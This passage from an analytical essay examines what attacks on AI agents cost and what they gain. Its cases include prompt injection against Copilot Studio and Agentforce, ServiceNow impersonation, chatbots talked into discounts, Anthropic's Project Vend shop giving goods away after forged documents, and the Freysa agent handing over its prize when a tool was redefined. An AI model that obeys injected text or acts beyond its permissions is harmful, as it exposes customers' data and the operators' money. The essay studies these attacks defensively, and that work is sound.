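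The attacker in this case cannot choose when the theft happens, and it never happens if employees process leads without the AI. The attacker also gets no reply to learn from if the instructions fail. But submitting a form takes almost no effort or money, and the attacker can submit one to every company that has the feature. Noma did not say how many companies were vulnerable, only that any organisation using Agentforce with Web-to-Lead could have been affected. Çelebi (2025) reports in *Salesforce Agentforce hit by Noma “ForcedLeak” exploit* that the flaw was scored 9.4 out of 10 for severity.

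Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. Salesforce bought back the domain and, from 8 September, stopped its agents from sending output to addresses outside a trusted list. In an alert quoted by The Hacker News, Salesforce described this as protection against data escaping "after a successful prompt injection", so it evidently expected some injections to keep working.

A few weeks earlier, in August 2025, Salesforce had also made its standard agents ask for confirmation before resetting a password, cancelling an order or changing a customer's contact details, according to its *Security Advisories*. This lets an honest user refuse the action if hidden text has hijacked the conversation, but it doesn't help if the person confirming is the attacker.

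### What an attacker needed at ServiceNow

Large organisations use ServiceNow to run their internal help desks. Employees ask its chatbot, Virtual Agent, to order a laptop, report a fault or reset a password, often from a chat program such as Slack. The chatbot originally followed fixed scripts, but ServiceNow later connected it to AI agents that could plan and carry out tasks. AppOmni published an attack on this connection in January 2026, and its researcher Aaron Costello called it BodySnatcher.

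The connection accepted the same secret code at every organisation, so anyone who learned the code could contact the chatbot at all of them. It also identified senders by email address alone, without a password or 2FA. Anyone with the code could therefore impersonate a company's administrator using only that administrator's email address. Work addresses usually follow a pattern such as first name and surname, and many are public.

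AppOmni judged that impersonation alone would have achieved little. An attacker could message the human support staff in the administrator's name and ask them to create an account. But the staff's replies would go to an address the attacker did not control, so the attacker could not answer their questions or doubts.

An AI agent made the impersonation far more dangerous. ServiceNow gave its customers an example agent that could create records anywhere in their database. Costello posed as an administrator and told this agent to create a new user and make that user an administrator. The agent asked for confirmation before each step. Costello could not see the questions, but could guess when they would arrive, wait about ten seconds and send an approval. Costello then used the ordinary forgotten-password page to get a password for the new account.

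Finding this took expert knowledge of ServiceNow's software and administrator access to a copy of it, but repeating the attack at another organisation would have taken only a few messages and one email address. The secret code, the example agent and the administrator role had the same identifiers at every organisation. This is the most extreme case of reusing one discovery against many targets.

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and within a week ServiceNow had replaced the secret code and removed the example agent. That protected most customers at once, because ServiceNow runs the software for them, but organisations running their own copies had to install an update. NIST published *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the flaw's entry in the US government's database of software flaws, on 12 January, so those organisations had over ten weeks to update before everyone else could learn of the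 flaw from the official entry.

### Why partial answers and refusals matter

An attacker collecting information keeps whatever each attempt reveals, while a thief who fails to steal an account usually has to start again. Suppose an attacker needs five facts and has a 20% chance of getting each one when asking for it. If the attacker had to get all five in one conversation, asking for each once, the chance of success would be 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125. That would take 3,125 conversations on average and cost about $156 at five cents each. If the attacker instead asks for one fact per conversation and keeps the answers, each fact takes five conversations on average, so all five take 25 and cost $1.25.

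By the same arithmetic, small leaks from a large database are dangerous. One of Coinbase's bribed support workers allegedly took as many as 200 photographs of customer accounts in a day. At Zenity's estimate of 100 rows per email, an agent with similar access would leak that many records in two messages, without a corrupt employee. Records on all 69,000 affected customers would take 690 messages, or about $35 at five cents each. Both figures assume that the agent sends new rows every time and that nobody notices.

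Attackers can also learn from being refused access. When Zenity's program tried an address, Microsoft's system responded differently depending on whether the agent there was open to everyone, required a login or didn't exist. The login response confirms that there is an agent at the address, so the attacker knows it may be worth stealing an employee's login to reach it. The attacker would learn much less if the system gave the same response when an agent required a login as when there was no agent.

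The more detailed a refusal is, the more it reveals. Someone guessing the day and month of a customer's birth needs about 183 guesses on average if the desk says only that a guess is wrong. If the desk also says whether the true date is earlier or later in the year, nine guesses are always enough, because each guess can rule out about half the remaining dates. The AT&T employee who told a caller whether guesses were getting closer gave away this kind of information. An AI agent trying to be helpful after a failed check could do the same for thousands of callers.

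Any defence that judges one message at a time can miss this kind of probing. A question about colours, a list of tools and a hint about a date may each look harmless, so a filter may approve all of them. The company would have to recognise that they belong to the same campaign, which is difficult if the attacker spreads them over many conversations and identities. The stop probability q is therefore likely to be lower for probing than for an obvious attempt at theft.

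### Flaws in the model and flaws in permissions

Zenity's attack worked because the model treated a stranger's email as instructions and because the company had given the agent more access than its job required. The agent could read any customer's record and send email to any address. If software had limited it to the sender's own record and to support staff's addresses, the same prompt injection would have extracted nothing of value. In its marketing, Zenity calls the demonstration agent misconfigured and says that untrusted users could reach it with privileged permissions.

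Noma's attack exploited the same weakness of the model, since the agent couldn't distinguish a visitor's text from an employee's request. But the attack could extract data only because Salesforce had let a trusted domain lapse.

The model was hardly at fault at ServiceNow, since it carried out what looked like an order from an administrator, and better judgement about language would have made little difference. The case resembles the Instagram thefts, which resulted from a faulty address check. The flaw's public record at GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database, uses ServiceNow's own classification, "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", and ServiceNow's description there mentions impersonation but not AI agents. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-18886* describes a later flaw in ServiceNow's AI platform that also concerned access rather than persuasion, and let strangers create or change data.

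An agent's permissions can also expose every customer's records. Microsoft describes agents that act with the permissions of the employee who built them, whoever is using them. A builder in the support department may have good reason to see every customer's file. If the agent inherits that access and has no login, anyone who finds it can use it to see those files. The builder may not have intended to share anything, and some tools gave agents their builder's permissions by default.

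The type of repair affects how long an attacker's method remains useful. A filter that recognises one malicious email blocks that wording, but the attacker can look for another. Removing the agent's access to other customers' records stops any wording from reaching them. Microsoft's filter was quick to apply to all agents at once, whereas permissions depend on what each company wants its agent to do. Salesforce's trusted list falls between the two, because it blocks one route out of the system whatever the attacker writes. According to a later report on longform.social, Capsule Security, another security company, had found new ways to inject instructions through forms in both Copilot Studio and Agentforce.

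### Checking the finders' claims

| | Copilot Studio | Agentforce | ServiceNow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access required | An email to the agent's inbox | A public web form, and an employee who later uses the AI on the entry | A shared secret code and a victim's email address |
| Cost once the method was known | Almost nothing | $5 for the domain, plus a rented server | Almost nothing |
| Data exposed in the test | A file of about 10 rows and dozens of test records | Email addresses of sales leads | Administrator access to a whole system |
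| Organisations exposed | Unknown; Zenity warned of over 3,500 open agents | Unknown | Unknown |
| Time from report to main repair | 62 days | 42 days | 7 days |
| Known abuse | None reported | None reported | None known to ServiceNow at disclosure |

The vendors' responses confirm that all three attacks worked. Microsoft paid for Zenity's finding, Salesforce acknowledged Noma's and changed its product, and ServiceNow credited AppOmni. The finders' statements about scale and importance have much weaker support. AppOmni wrote that nearly half of its Fortune 100 customers used the affected ServiceNow applications. That figure doesn't cover the rest of the Fortune 100 or show how many of those customers had the vulnerable versions. AppOmni also called the flaw the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far, in an article that ends by promoting its own product. Noma, which had recently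 raised $100 million according to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*, wrote that its $5 domain could be worth millions to a customer, but it did not estimate what stolen sales leads would sell for.

None of the three demonstrations led to a known theft. Red Hot Cyber quotes ServiceNow as saying it was not aware of anyone exploiting the flaw against its customers. On 14 January 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation, though it judged that attackers could automate the attack. Organisations that had not updated remained at risk. In November 2026, the GCVE record included a statistical forecast of about a 53% chance that someone would try to exploit the flaw within a month.

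The lack of known thefts is better evidence for ServiceNow than for the other two. An attacker who copied AppOmni's demonstration would create an administrator nobody had requested, and a company can look for that. Stolen records are harder to spot because the agent routinely looks up customers and sends emails. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) compares the search for one log entry, in which an agent sent 500 customer records to Russia, to looking for a needle in a haystack.

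## AI shops talked into discounts

Unlike thieves, the researchers who extracted customer records from business agents did not have to sell them. Herley thinks this last step, monetisation, is usually the hard part. Discounts are a good way to study monetisation because a discount has an obvious cash value but is worth nothing until the shop hands over the goods.

### An 80% discount at a small British shop

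In February 2026, the owner of a small online shop in the UK asked for legal advice on Reddit. dev.ua's *A shopper in Britain convinced an AI assistant* quotes the owner's story. The shop's chatbot answered questions from 6 p.m. to 9 a.m., when the owner was away, and could record orders and contact details. It had worked well for over six months before one customer spent an hour talking to it. The customer got it to demonstrate its arithmetic, steered it towards percentage discounts on a theoretical order and pretended to be impressed. The chatbot made up a code for 25% off, then raised the discount to 80%.

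The ordering system rejected the code because the shop's software had no record of it. According to Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, the customer then paid a deposit on the order and put the code in the comments. The owner cancelled the order, returned the deposit and explained that the code was invalid. The customer threatened to sue.

Both accounts rely on the owner's Reddit post. Nobody seems to have published the chat or the customer's version, so the details may be wrong or one-sided.

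If the story is true, the shop's fixed check worked. The chatbot could promise any discount, but it could not change a price. The customer got around the check by writing to a person, who happened to own the business. At a larger company, an employee packing orders might have seen a code that the company's own chatbot had issued and applied it.

dev.ua describes the order as £8,000 worth of goods. Assuming that was the price before the discount, the customer would have paid £1,600.

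| What happens to the order | Customer's gain for one hour |
|---|---|
| The shop honours the discount, and the customer wanted the goods anyway | £6,400 |
| The shop honours the discount, and the customer resells the goods for half price | £2,400 |
| The shop cancels and returns the deposit | £0 |

Someone who values an hour at £15 and plans to resell the goods would break even if one shop in 160 honoured an £8,000 order at 80% off. But each attempt also ties up a deposit and gives the shop a payment method and a delivery address, and owners read orders that large carefully. A £40 order might go through unchecked, but the discount would save only £32, which is poor pay for spending an hour on flattery and giving the shop one's address. If a program did the talking for a few pence, small orders would become more attractive than large ones.

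The owner could hardly have kept a human salesperson on an hour-long conversation about imaginary discounts. Running the chatbot that long cost the shop almost nothing, so nothing prompted the bot to end the chat.

### Whether a shop has to keep its chatbot's promises

The customer's threat to sue raises the question of apparent authority. An employee has actual authority to do what the employer has permitted, and apparent authority to make a deal if the employer's conduct leads a reasonable customer to believe the employee can make it. Apparent authority may bind the employer to a deal it never permitted.

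Hinojosa argues that courts should apply this doctrine to chatbots. A business chooses to install the chatbot, puts its own brand on it and can monitor it, while a customer cannot tell which of the chatbot's promises the business has approved. Some businesses let software bargain, which makes it more reasonable for a customer to believe that a chatbot's promise is approved. *To get a discount from this mattress company, you have to negotiate* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) describes a seller whose customers had to haggle with a chatbot called Nibble. One objection is that liability would discourage companies from trying AI. Hinojosa replies that it would encourage them to make their chatbots more accurate and keep people involved, and that customers shouldn't have to subsidise cheaper service.

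The argument is persuasive when a customer asks a question and believes the answer, but much weaker when someone spends an hour pushing a discount up and then sees the ordering system reject the code. Hinojosa accepts that the customer's behaviour makes the British case easier to resolve.

In the best-known ruling on a chatbot's promise, the customer was honest. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes how Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares after his grandmother's death. The chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days, but the airline had no such policy. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, which a tribunal in British Columbia called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to give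 accurate information. Manatt's *AI Gone Wild* gives the refund as C$650.88.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, takes a similar view. In March 2026 it told businesses that they are responsible if their AI agent does something illegal, and it listed processing refunds as one use of such agents (CMA, 2026). The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains that a business is responsible for an agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. But these rules exist to make businesses treat customers fairly, and they offer little to a customer who has tricked the business.

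Publicity can make a company keep a chatbot's promise faster than a court can. In 2026, a chatbot called Quinn at the dealership BMW Toronto offered a customer C$27,162.79 for his car, apparently confusing the amount he still owed on his loan with the price the dealership would pay. The Autopian reports that he then asked for C$28,000, which the chatbot called reasonable, and that a sales consultant phoned moments later to withdraw the offer. After the broadcaster CBC contacted the dealership, it reinstated the original offer, which cost it about C$7,000, according to Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026).

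Suing or going to the press is little use to a criminal, because both mean giving a real name and producing the chat, which would show how the customer got the deal. A criminal needs to have the goods or money before anyone at the company objects.

### Free goods at Anthropic's office

Delivery was much less of an obstacle in a shop that a Claude model from the AI developer Anthropic ran at the company's San Francisco office in 2025. Anthropic's partner Andon Labs, which tests AI models, built and stocked the shop. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The model, nicknamed Claudius, had instructions to make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with its customers, Anthropic's staff, over the workplace chat service Slack.

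Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the first report on the shop, came out in June 2025 after about a month of trading. Customers had talked the model into giving out numerous discount codes, and many others then used those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted them. The model gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, which caused the shop's steepest loss. When an employee questioned a 25% staff discount in a shop where almost every customer was staff, the model agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

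The same model refused when staff asked how to make harmful substances. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too willing to grant requests such as discounts. A model's refusal to discuss dangerous chemicals is therefore weak evidence of how it will respond to a customer who wants 25% off.

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report, published in December 2025, describes changes to the AI shopkeeper. Anthropic switched to newer models and let the shopkeeper see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before ordering. The shopkeeper also had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. A second AI agent, Seymour Cash, became its chief executive and had to approve financial decisions.

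After the second agent arrived as chief executive, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A refund gives up the whole price, so one extra refund costs as much as four 25% discounts on the same item. The second agent rejected over a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started to make money in spite of its chief executive. Both agents ran on the same model, and a customer's story that convinced one was likely to convince the other.

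Anthropic found the compulsory research among the most useful changes, and better instructions also reduced unwise discounts. It is unclear how much each change contributed, because Anthropic made many of them at around the same time and staff were getting tired of asking for deals. Some had moved on to other tricks, and a few tried to buy gold bars below the market price. Gold is easy to resell, so a thief would be more likely to want it than crisps. The model still had to go through a human before buying anything.

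### The newsroom trial

In mid-November 2025, Anthropic let the *Wall Street Journal* try the shop for three weeks. Joanna Stern, who stocked it, described the result in an article that To Vima, a Greek news site, also carried. The model kept to its rules while only a few colleagues were in the Slack channel, but then nearly 70 journalists joined. One of them, Katherine Long, spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced that everything would be free for a day. Another journalist, Rob Barry, then cited a fake company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, told the model it was breaking that rule, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. The model cut every price to zero.

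The model also bought a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them away. By then the shop was more than $1,000 in the red, or about $15 per journalist. The *Journal* later returned the PlayStation.

Long's 140 messages resemble the discovery cost F, which an attacker bears only once. If the messages took three hours, that is under three minutes for each of the 70 people who could take free snacks. The others did not have to repeat the argument, because the model changed the price for everybody. Most support chats are private, so a customer who wins a discount there changes only their own price. Other customers would have to learn the argument and try it themselves, as the Instagram thieves did with the videos on Telegram.

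After a week, Anthropic installed a newer model and the chief executive agent. For a while they refused price cuts. Long then produced a forged company document and minutes of a board meeting that had supposedly suspended the chief executive's powers and ended all sales for profit. The shopkeeper passed these on to the chief executive, which eventually accepted them, and everything was free again. Lee and colleagues found the same weakness at the mobile carriers, where callers could create the evidence that staff relied on. Adding a second approver did not help because neither agent could check the documents against anything outside the conversation. The British shop rejected the code through a much simpler check against a list of valid codes that no customer could edit.

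### Why these customers are a poor guide to criminals

The journalists and Anthropic's staff could try as often as they liked, under their own names, without losing access to the shop. In the model's terms, the stop probability q and the restart cost r were close to zero. Their success shows that a patient group can eventually wear down an AI seller, but not how often someone who gets blocked after a few refusals would succeed. Anthropic's Logan Graham told Stern that the newsroom's AI model had fewer safeguards than the ones ordinary customers use, and the company suspected that the long conversation history had made it lose track of its rules.

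The gains were small too. The newsroom's shop had no locks and relied on honesty, so a thief could have taken the crisps without talking to anyone. Most participants wanted amusement or were testing the system. The British customer may have wanted the goods, but had no way to make the shop send them.

A criminal would look for a concession that pays out at once, even if it is much smaller than a discount on a large order. Suppose a thief gets £50 gift cards from an AI support agent and sells them for £35 each, but the company cancels one in five before the thief can sell it. The thief makes an average of £28 per card. Now suppose shops honour one in a hundred £8,000 orders placed at an 80% discount, and the thief resells the goods for half the full price. The thief makes an average of £24 per order. On these invented numbers, a gift card is worth more to the thief than an order 160 times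 its size, and it needs no deposit or delivery address.

Refunds can be even better for a thief, who may end up with both the money and the goods. Practical Ecommerce's *AI Makes Refund Evidence Easier to Fake* explains that merchants often let customers keep cheap or perishable goods because shipping and inspecting them would cost more than they are worth.

### Refund fraud and AI agents

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no well-documented case of criminals getting refunds out of an AI support agent, but there is evidence that it could work. In *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, Zhang (2025) tested five models in simulations, using 100 scripts designed to win refunds, rebookings and other concessions that company policy did not allow. Airline support was the easiest to exploit.

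Criminals already use AI to get refunds from human employees. Axios' *Deepfakes flood retailers ahead of peak holiday shopping* (2025) describes a recorded call in which a bot asked a retailer to refund a lost package. The voice was patchy and robotic, and the bot ignored some of the questions. But it had a real order number and the customer's name and last four phone digits, and the employee issued the refund. Pindrop, which sells software for detecting fake voices, told Axios that one large retailer was getting more than 1,000 AI-generated calls a day, but did not say how many succeeded. Frank on Fraud (2025) connects the bots to professional refunders, who trick retailers into paying and whose trade grew during the pandemic.

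Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Voice and Virtual Meeting Fraud Surges 1000%+* reports Pindrop's finding that some bots call a company's automated phone menu to learn which choices trigger a security check, then use that knowledge in a later fraud. Criminals could presumably probe an AI support agent the same way.

Other criminals use AI to fake evidence for refund claims. *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (2026), a study of merchants and platform workers, found organised groups doing this. Merchants had no dedicated tools for detecting the fakes and, with perishable goods, often had nothing to compare a photograph with. A writer for Practical Ecommerce warns that automated refund systems are especially likely to accept such images, but had seen no credible figures for AI-assisted refund fraud in the United States. American retailers handled about $849.9 billion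 of returns in 2025, and the industry estimates that roughly 9% of that, or about $76 billion, was fraudulent, including fraud that didn't involve AI.

Two other reports, both published by PYMNTS in 2026, concern irreversible payments but not AI support agents. *Gift Card Loophole Gives Hackers a New Way to Cash Out* describes thieves who hijack accounts on AI platforms and use the stored payment details to buy gifts, which bypasses 2FA. *False Claims Take a Bigger Share of Fraud Dollars* covers a survey in which false claims made up 4.5% of money lost to fraud, about double the share a year earlier. It adds that a bank can recognise a false claim and still lose the money.

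The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that AI support agents resist refund fraud. A successful false claim leaves the same record as an honest one, and a company that discovers the fraud has little reason to announce it. Criminals may also have had no need to switch to AI agents while a robotic voice and three facts about an order were still enough to get a refund from a human agent.

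## Freysa: an AI agent that charged for every attempt

The *Wall Street Journal*'s reporters could keep arguing with their office shopkeeper because each attempt was free, but players of Freysa, an online game that opened on 22 November 2024, had to pay for every message they sent. The developers put a language model, also called Freysa, in charge of a prize held in ether, a cryptocurrency, and instructed it never to give the money away. Anyone could play, and if the model approved a transfer, the sender received the whole prize and the game ended.

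### The price of a message

SourcePulse's *agent by 0xfreysa*, a summary of the project's published documentation, gives the pricing rule. The first message cost $10, and each later one cost 0.78% more than the one before, up to a maximum of $4,500. Below that cap, the fee for message n was

$10 × 1.0078ⁿ⁻¹

The prize started at $3,000 and grew by 70% of every fee. Accounts differ on where the other 30% went. The Decoder's *Hacker wins $47,000 by tricking AI chatbot with smart prompting* reports that it went to the developer. According to emailed answers quoted in The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*, half of that 30% went back to players and half funded later rounds. The answers were written in Freysa's name and passed on by the developers.

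Starlog's *Freysa* adds that each message was limited to 1,000 characters and that the model read at least ten earlier messages along with each new one. If nobody had won after 1,500 messages, a timer would have started, and an hour without a message would have ended the game. The last sender would then have received 10% of the prize, and all the players would have shared the rest according to how many messages they had sent.

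Freysa was a self-authorising agent in its simplest form, and software paid out as soon as the model called the right tool.

### Checking the results

The Block reports that 195 players made 482 attempts, that the last one cost $449.22 and that the winner received $47,316.05. The project's post on X, quoted in Coinspeaker's *Freysa AI Surrenders $47,000 Prize after Clever User Exploits Language Loophole*, gives the same numbers of players and attempts. Willison, in *0xfreysa/agent*, also gives those numbers but puts the last fee at $444.36 and the prize at around $45,000. These small differences could come from converting ether into dollars at different times.

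The fee formula produces lower sums than those reported. Message 482 should have cost $419.82 and all 482 messages $52,961, which would have made a prize of $40,073. A 7% rise in the dollar price of ether during the game would explain the last fee, but would raise the expected prize only to about $42,900. That leaves about $4,400 unexplained. Perhaps the developers put in more than $3,000 at the start. Working backwards from the reported prize gives total player spending of about $63,300.

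Two widely copied figures are wrong. The Decoder writes that fees eventually reached $4,500, but the last message was number 482, and the formula would not reach that cap until message 788. It also gives $418.93 as the average cost of a message, which would mean that players spent $202,000 and the prize exceeded $141,000. The average was about $110. Somebody probably mistook the last fee for the average, since $418.93 is very close to the formula's price for message 482.

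### Why the last message worked

Earlier players had posed as security auditors or made philosophical and emotional appeals, and the model had answered that its core directive ruled out any payment. The winner, who used the name p0pular.eth, got the prize without asking the model to break that directive. According to The Decoder, the player posed as someone with administrator access and stopped the model from giving its usual warnings. The player then redefined the tool that released the prize as a tool for accepting money, and offered to donate $100. The model called the tool to accept the donation, and the software sent the player the whole prize.

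This was prompt injection, unlike the lies about lost phones and faulty SIM cards that worked on human staff. After reading the message, the model could apparently still have stated its rule correctly, but it was wrong about what its own tool did. Software could have caught the error without interpreting the conversation, by checking whether $100 had arrived or which way the money was about to move.

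The winner also knew which tool to redefine because, as Willison points out, anyone could inspect Freysa's instructions and source code, which included the tool's name and purpose. Someone attacking a support agent usually has to discover these details by probing, as Zenity's researchers did when they got their demonstration agent to list its tools.

### What players learned from each other's failures

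Freysa's chat was public, so players could read every earlier attempt and the reply to it before paying for another. Nobody has measured how much this helped, but a simple example gives a rough idea. Suppose 50 approaches look equally plausible and only one works. Players who choose at random because they cannot see each other's attempts need 50 attempts on average to find it, while players who see every failure and never repeat one need about 25. Public failures therefore halve the cost of the search if each rules out only one approach. They save much more if a reply shows why an approach failed, because one failure can then rule out dozens of others.

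A contest with hidden replies suggests that attackers can manage without this help. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a one-person team that won by starting with simple prompts and testing each addition. The winner solved 36 levels without seeing the model's replies, but would have liked to see them, and remarked that a real attacker would practise on their own account first. This is possible at most support desks, because a thief can open an account at the same company, ask the AI support agent to recover it, and read every reply without arousing much suspicion.

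A player who paid for a failed message in Freysa got only a small part of its value, because everyone else learned the same lesson for free. Each player therefore had a reason to let others go first, but waiting meant a higher fee and the risk that someone else would win. Thieves who target a support desk face a somewhat different choice, since their chats are private and one success doesn't end the opportunity. They can keep a lesson to themselves, sell it, or post it on Telegram, as the Instagram thieves did.

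### What one more try was worth

A player who cares only about money should pay for a message if its chance of winning exceeds the break-even rate, which is the fee divided by the prize. This table shows the fee and the prize, calculated from the published rules. The prize includes the 70% of each fee that was added to it before the model replied.

| Message | Fee | Total spent so far | Prize | Success rate needed |
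|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00 | $10 | $3,007 | 1 in 301 |
| 100 | $21.58 | $1,506 | $4,054 | 1 in 188 |
| 200 | $46.94 | $4,782 | $6,348 | 1 in 135 |
| 300 | $102.08 | $11,907 | $11,335 | 1 in 111 |
| 400 | $222.01 | $27,402 | $22,182 | 1 in 100 |
| 482 | $419.82 | $52,961 | $40,073 | 1 in 95 |

The fee rose 42-fold, but the chance of winning that a player needed to break even only tripled, because the prize grew too. If the prize had stayed at $3,000, the last player would have needed a chance of about 1 in 7. At message 400, a failed attempt raised the next player's fee by $1.73 and the prize by $155.

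Under these rules, the rising fee could never have become much more of a deterrent, because the prize rose with it. When each fee is 0.78% higher than the last, the total of all fees approaches 129 times the latest fee. The prize received 70% of that total, or about 90 times the latest fee, so a player with a 1 in 90 chance of winning would have found every message worth buying, however high the fee went. Once the fee reached its $4,500 cap, the prize would have kept growing, and a smaller chance would have been enough. By message 1,500, the prize would have reached about $2.65 million, making a message worth buying at a 1 in 590 chance.

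Few players can have had odds that good. One message in 482 worked, which is a lower rate than even the first message needed. A single win is weak evidence about the true rate, but if every message had a 1% chance of working, there would have been less than a 1% chance that the first 481 all failed. Together, players paid between $53,000 and $63,000 and lost $13,000 to $16,000 of it, before counting any money the developers returned. The rule for dividing an unclaimed prize made early messages a better bet than the table suggests, since a $10 message would have earned about $1,600 if the game had run to 1,500 messages and then expired. That rule can't explain why people sent later messages, because by message 400 each one cost over $200 and the timer wouldn't start for another 1,100 messages.

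Some of the late players presumably thought they were much better than average, as the winner turned out to be. Others may have paid for amusement or for the fame of beating the machine. The developers later acknowledged that high fees put some people off, but the last 82 messages still brought in nearly half of all the money.

The OECD's *AI Bot Freysa Manipulated to Transfer $47K Prize Pool* (2024), an entry in a database of AI incidents, classifies the payout as real harm to property. That seems exaggerated, since the players paid into the prize knowing that somebody might win it.

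### Later rounds and similar contests

The developers cut the maximum fee to $20 for the second round because, they wrote as Freysa, "many humans were scared" by the cost of the first. The Block reports that a player won $12,920 in much the same way as before. The developers had seen how the first attack worked but had not blocked the general approach. At a $20 fee, a player trying for the final prize needed only a 1 in 646 chance of winning to break even on average.

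In the third round, the goal was to get the model to declare love within five messages. The developers raised the cap to $200, put 80% of fees into the prize and hid the model's instructions, revealing them gradually over seven days. A player won this round too and received $20,843. Bankless' *Freysa Act IV* describes a fourth round, in February 2025, in which players paid about 0.1 ether once instead of a fee per message. Each payment entered an AI "twin" that competed for influence with more than 1,200 others, so the round is little help in estimating the price of an attack.

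A much larger contest ended in early 2026. Stormrae (2026), the company that ran it, announced that 14,959 people had sent 64,526 prompts to an agent called King Arthur, and that five had succeeded and shared more than $28,000. The payout averaged about $5,600 per winner, or 43 cents per prompt sent. As in Freysa's first round, 70% of what players spent went into the prize. If purchases funded the whole prize, players spent an average of about 62 cents per prompt, compared with $110 in Freysa. They sent 134 times as many prompts, but only one in about 12,900 worked, compared with one in 482 for Freysa. King Arthur may have been harder to fool, or cheap prompts may have attracted more careless attempts, but the announcement doesn't include enough information to separate these explanations.

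Other organisers changed who profits from a failed attempt. In Nethermind's *Teeception* (2024), anyone can post an agent with a bounty and earn 20% of the fees from failed attacks. The project also advertises leaderboards and a hall of fame, so its designers evidently expected players to want recognition as well as money. Under Pitch Lucy's *Fees and Rewards*, the game collects fees in its own digital token, adds 80% of each fee to the bounty and destroys the rest. Vista Labs' *Hackagent Bounty* charges security researchers for each call to an agent to discourage spam, and adds the money to the bounty. Freysa's arithmetic shows that these two aims conflict.

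Uchibeke's *APort Vault CTF* describes a March 2026 contest in which players tried to talk AI bank tellers, across five levels, into moving simulated money. Separate software, made by Uchibeke's company, checked every transfer the model requested and made the final decision. On the top level, which carried a $5,000 bounty, that software was not permitted to approve any transfer, and all 879 attempts failed. The fixed check is better evidence of security than the number of failed attempts, because an agent exactly as weak as Freysa would have withstood 879 attempts about one time in six. A real support desk cannot copy that level because it has to approve some requests. The level below is closer to real work, and players who met its rules did get transfers through.

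### Charging at a support desk

A company that charged for support requests would keep the fee instead of adding it to a prize, so failed attempts would not make a stolen account more valuable. A given fee should therefore deter thieves more than it deterred Freysa's players. In the invented example where one attempt in fifty fools the AI support agent, a success costs about $4, and a $1 fee per attempt would add $50.

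The fee deters thieves much less once they have a working method. If half of their attempts succeed, a $1 fee adds only $2 to the cost of each success. The fee mostly makes it more expensive to find a method. A thief who needed 1,000 attempts to find one like the method used on Instagram would pay $1,000 in fees, or about five cents for each of the 20,225 accounts.

Honest customers would pay most of the fees. Suppose a desk receives 100,000 genuine requests a month and 1,000 fraudulent ones. A $1 fee would take $100,000 from customers and $1,000 from thieves, and some customers would give up on their accounts or go to a competitor. Small charges are easier to justify where nobody needs the service. For example, the rules of a puzzle contest run by Paradigm allow a $1 charge for each answer to one especially famous puzzle, while its ten prize puzzles are free.

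A refundable deposit would shift more of the cost to attackers. Suppose the company holds $10 during each request and keeps it only if it concludes the request was fraudulent. If it wrongly keeps the deposit on 1% of honest requests, honest customers lose an average of ten cents per request. If it recognises four in five of a thief's failed attempts as fraud, a thief who succeeds once in fifty attempts loses $392 per success. These figures hold only if the company can tell a thief from a customer who has forgotten the answers. The thief may also pay with a stolen card, and a customer who has lost both phone and wallet may have no way to pay.

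XMTP, a messaging network, plans something similar. Unsolicited messages might require a fee or a deposit, while conversations between people who have agreed to talk would stay free. A support desk could likewise exempt customers who have logged in. Most people who want a refund or a change of address would then pay nothing, but people who need to recover their accounts would still have to pay because they can't log in.

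Charging only after repeated failures would spare nearly all honest users the fee, but the company has to decide how to count failures. If it counts them by the user's identity and allows three free attempts, a thief who can get new identities for ten cents each needs 17 of them to make fifty attempts, which costs $1.70 and avoids the fee entirely. If it counts them by the account under attack, new identities don't help, but the real owner may have to pay because a thief has used up the free attempts. Counting by account also does nothing against a thief who tries each account once, which was probably the best plan at Instagram.

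## A public competition to break AI agents

In the spring of 2025, nearly 2,000 people attacked AI agents in a public competition. They could win money for succeeding and, unlike Freysa's players, did not have to pay for each message. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that they made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 60,000 times. That is enough data to show how an attacker's chances grow with persistence, which Freysa could not show because it had only one winner.

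### How the competition worked

Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran the competition on its website from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The main sponsor was the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers also contributed money. Players chatted with agents built on 22 language models, and the site hid the models' names. Each agent had a job and written rules. Its tools were simulated, so nobody could lose real money or data.

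The organisers wrote 44 scenarios and released them in four waves. Some closely resemble a support desk. In one, an agent working as a medical clerk could look up any of 100 patients but was instructed to look up only the current user. The player's task was to get another patient's records. The clerk was a self-authorising agent, and a fixed check comparing the requested patient with the logged-in user would have blocked every attempt.

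Other scenarios were much less serious. Croft's *Agent Red-Teaming* describes one in which players had to make a financial assistant explain why cereal is a soup. The total number of successes therefore includes trivial results like this one as well as serious ones such as leaked medical records.

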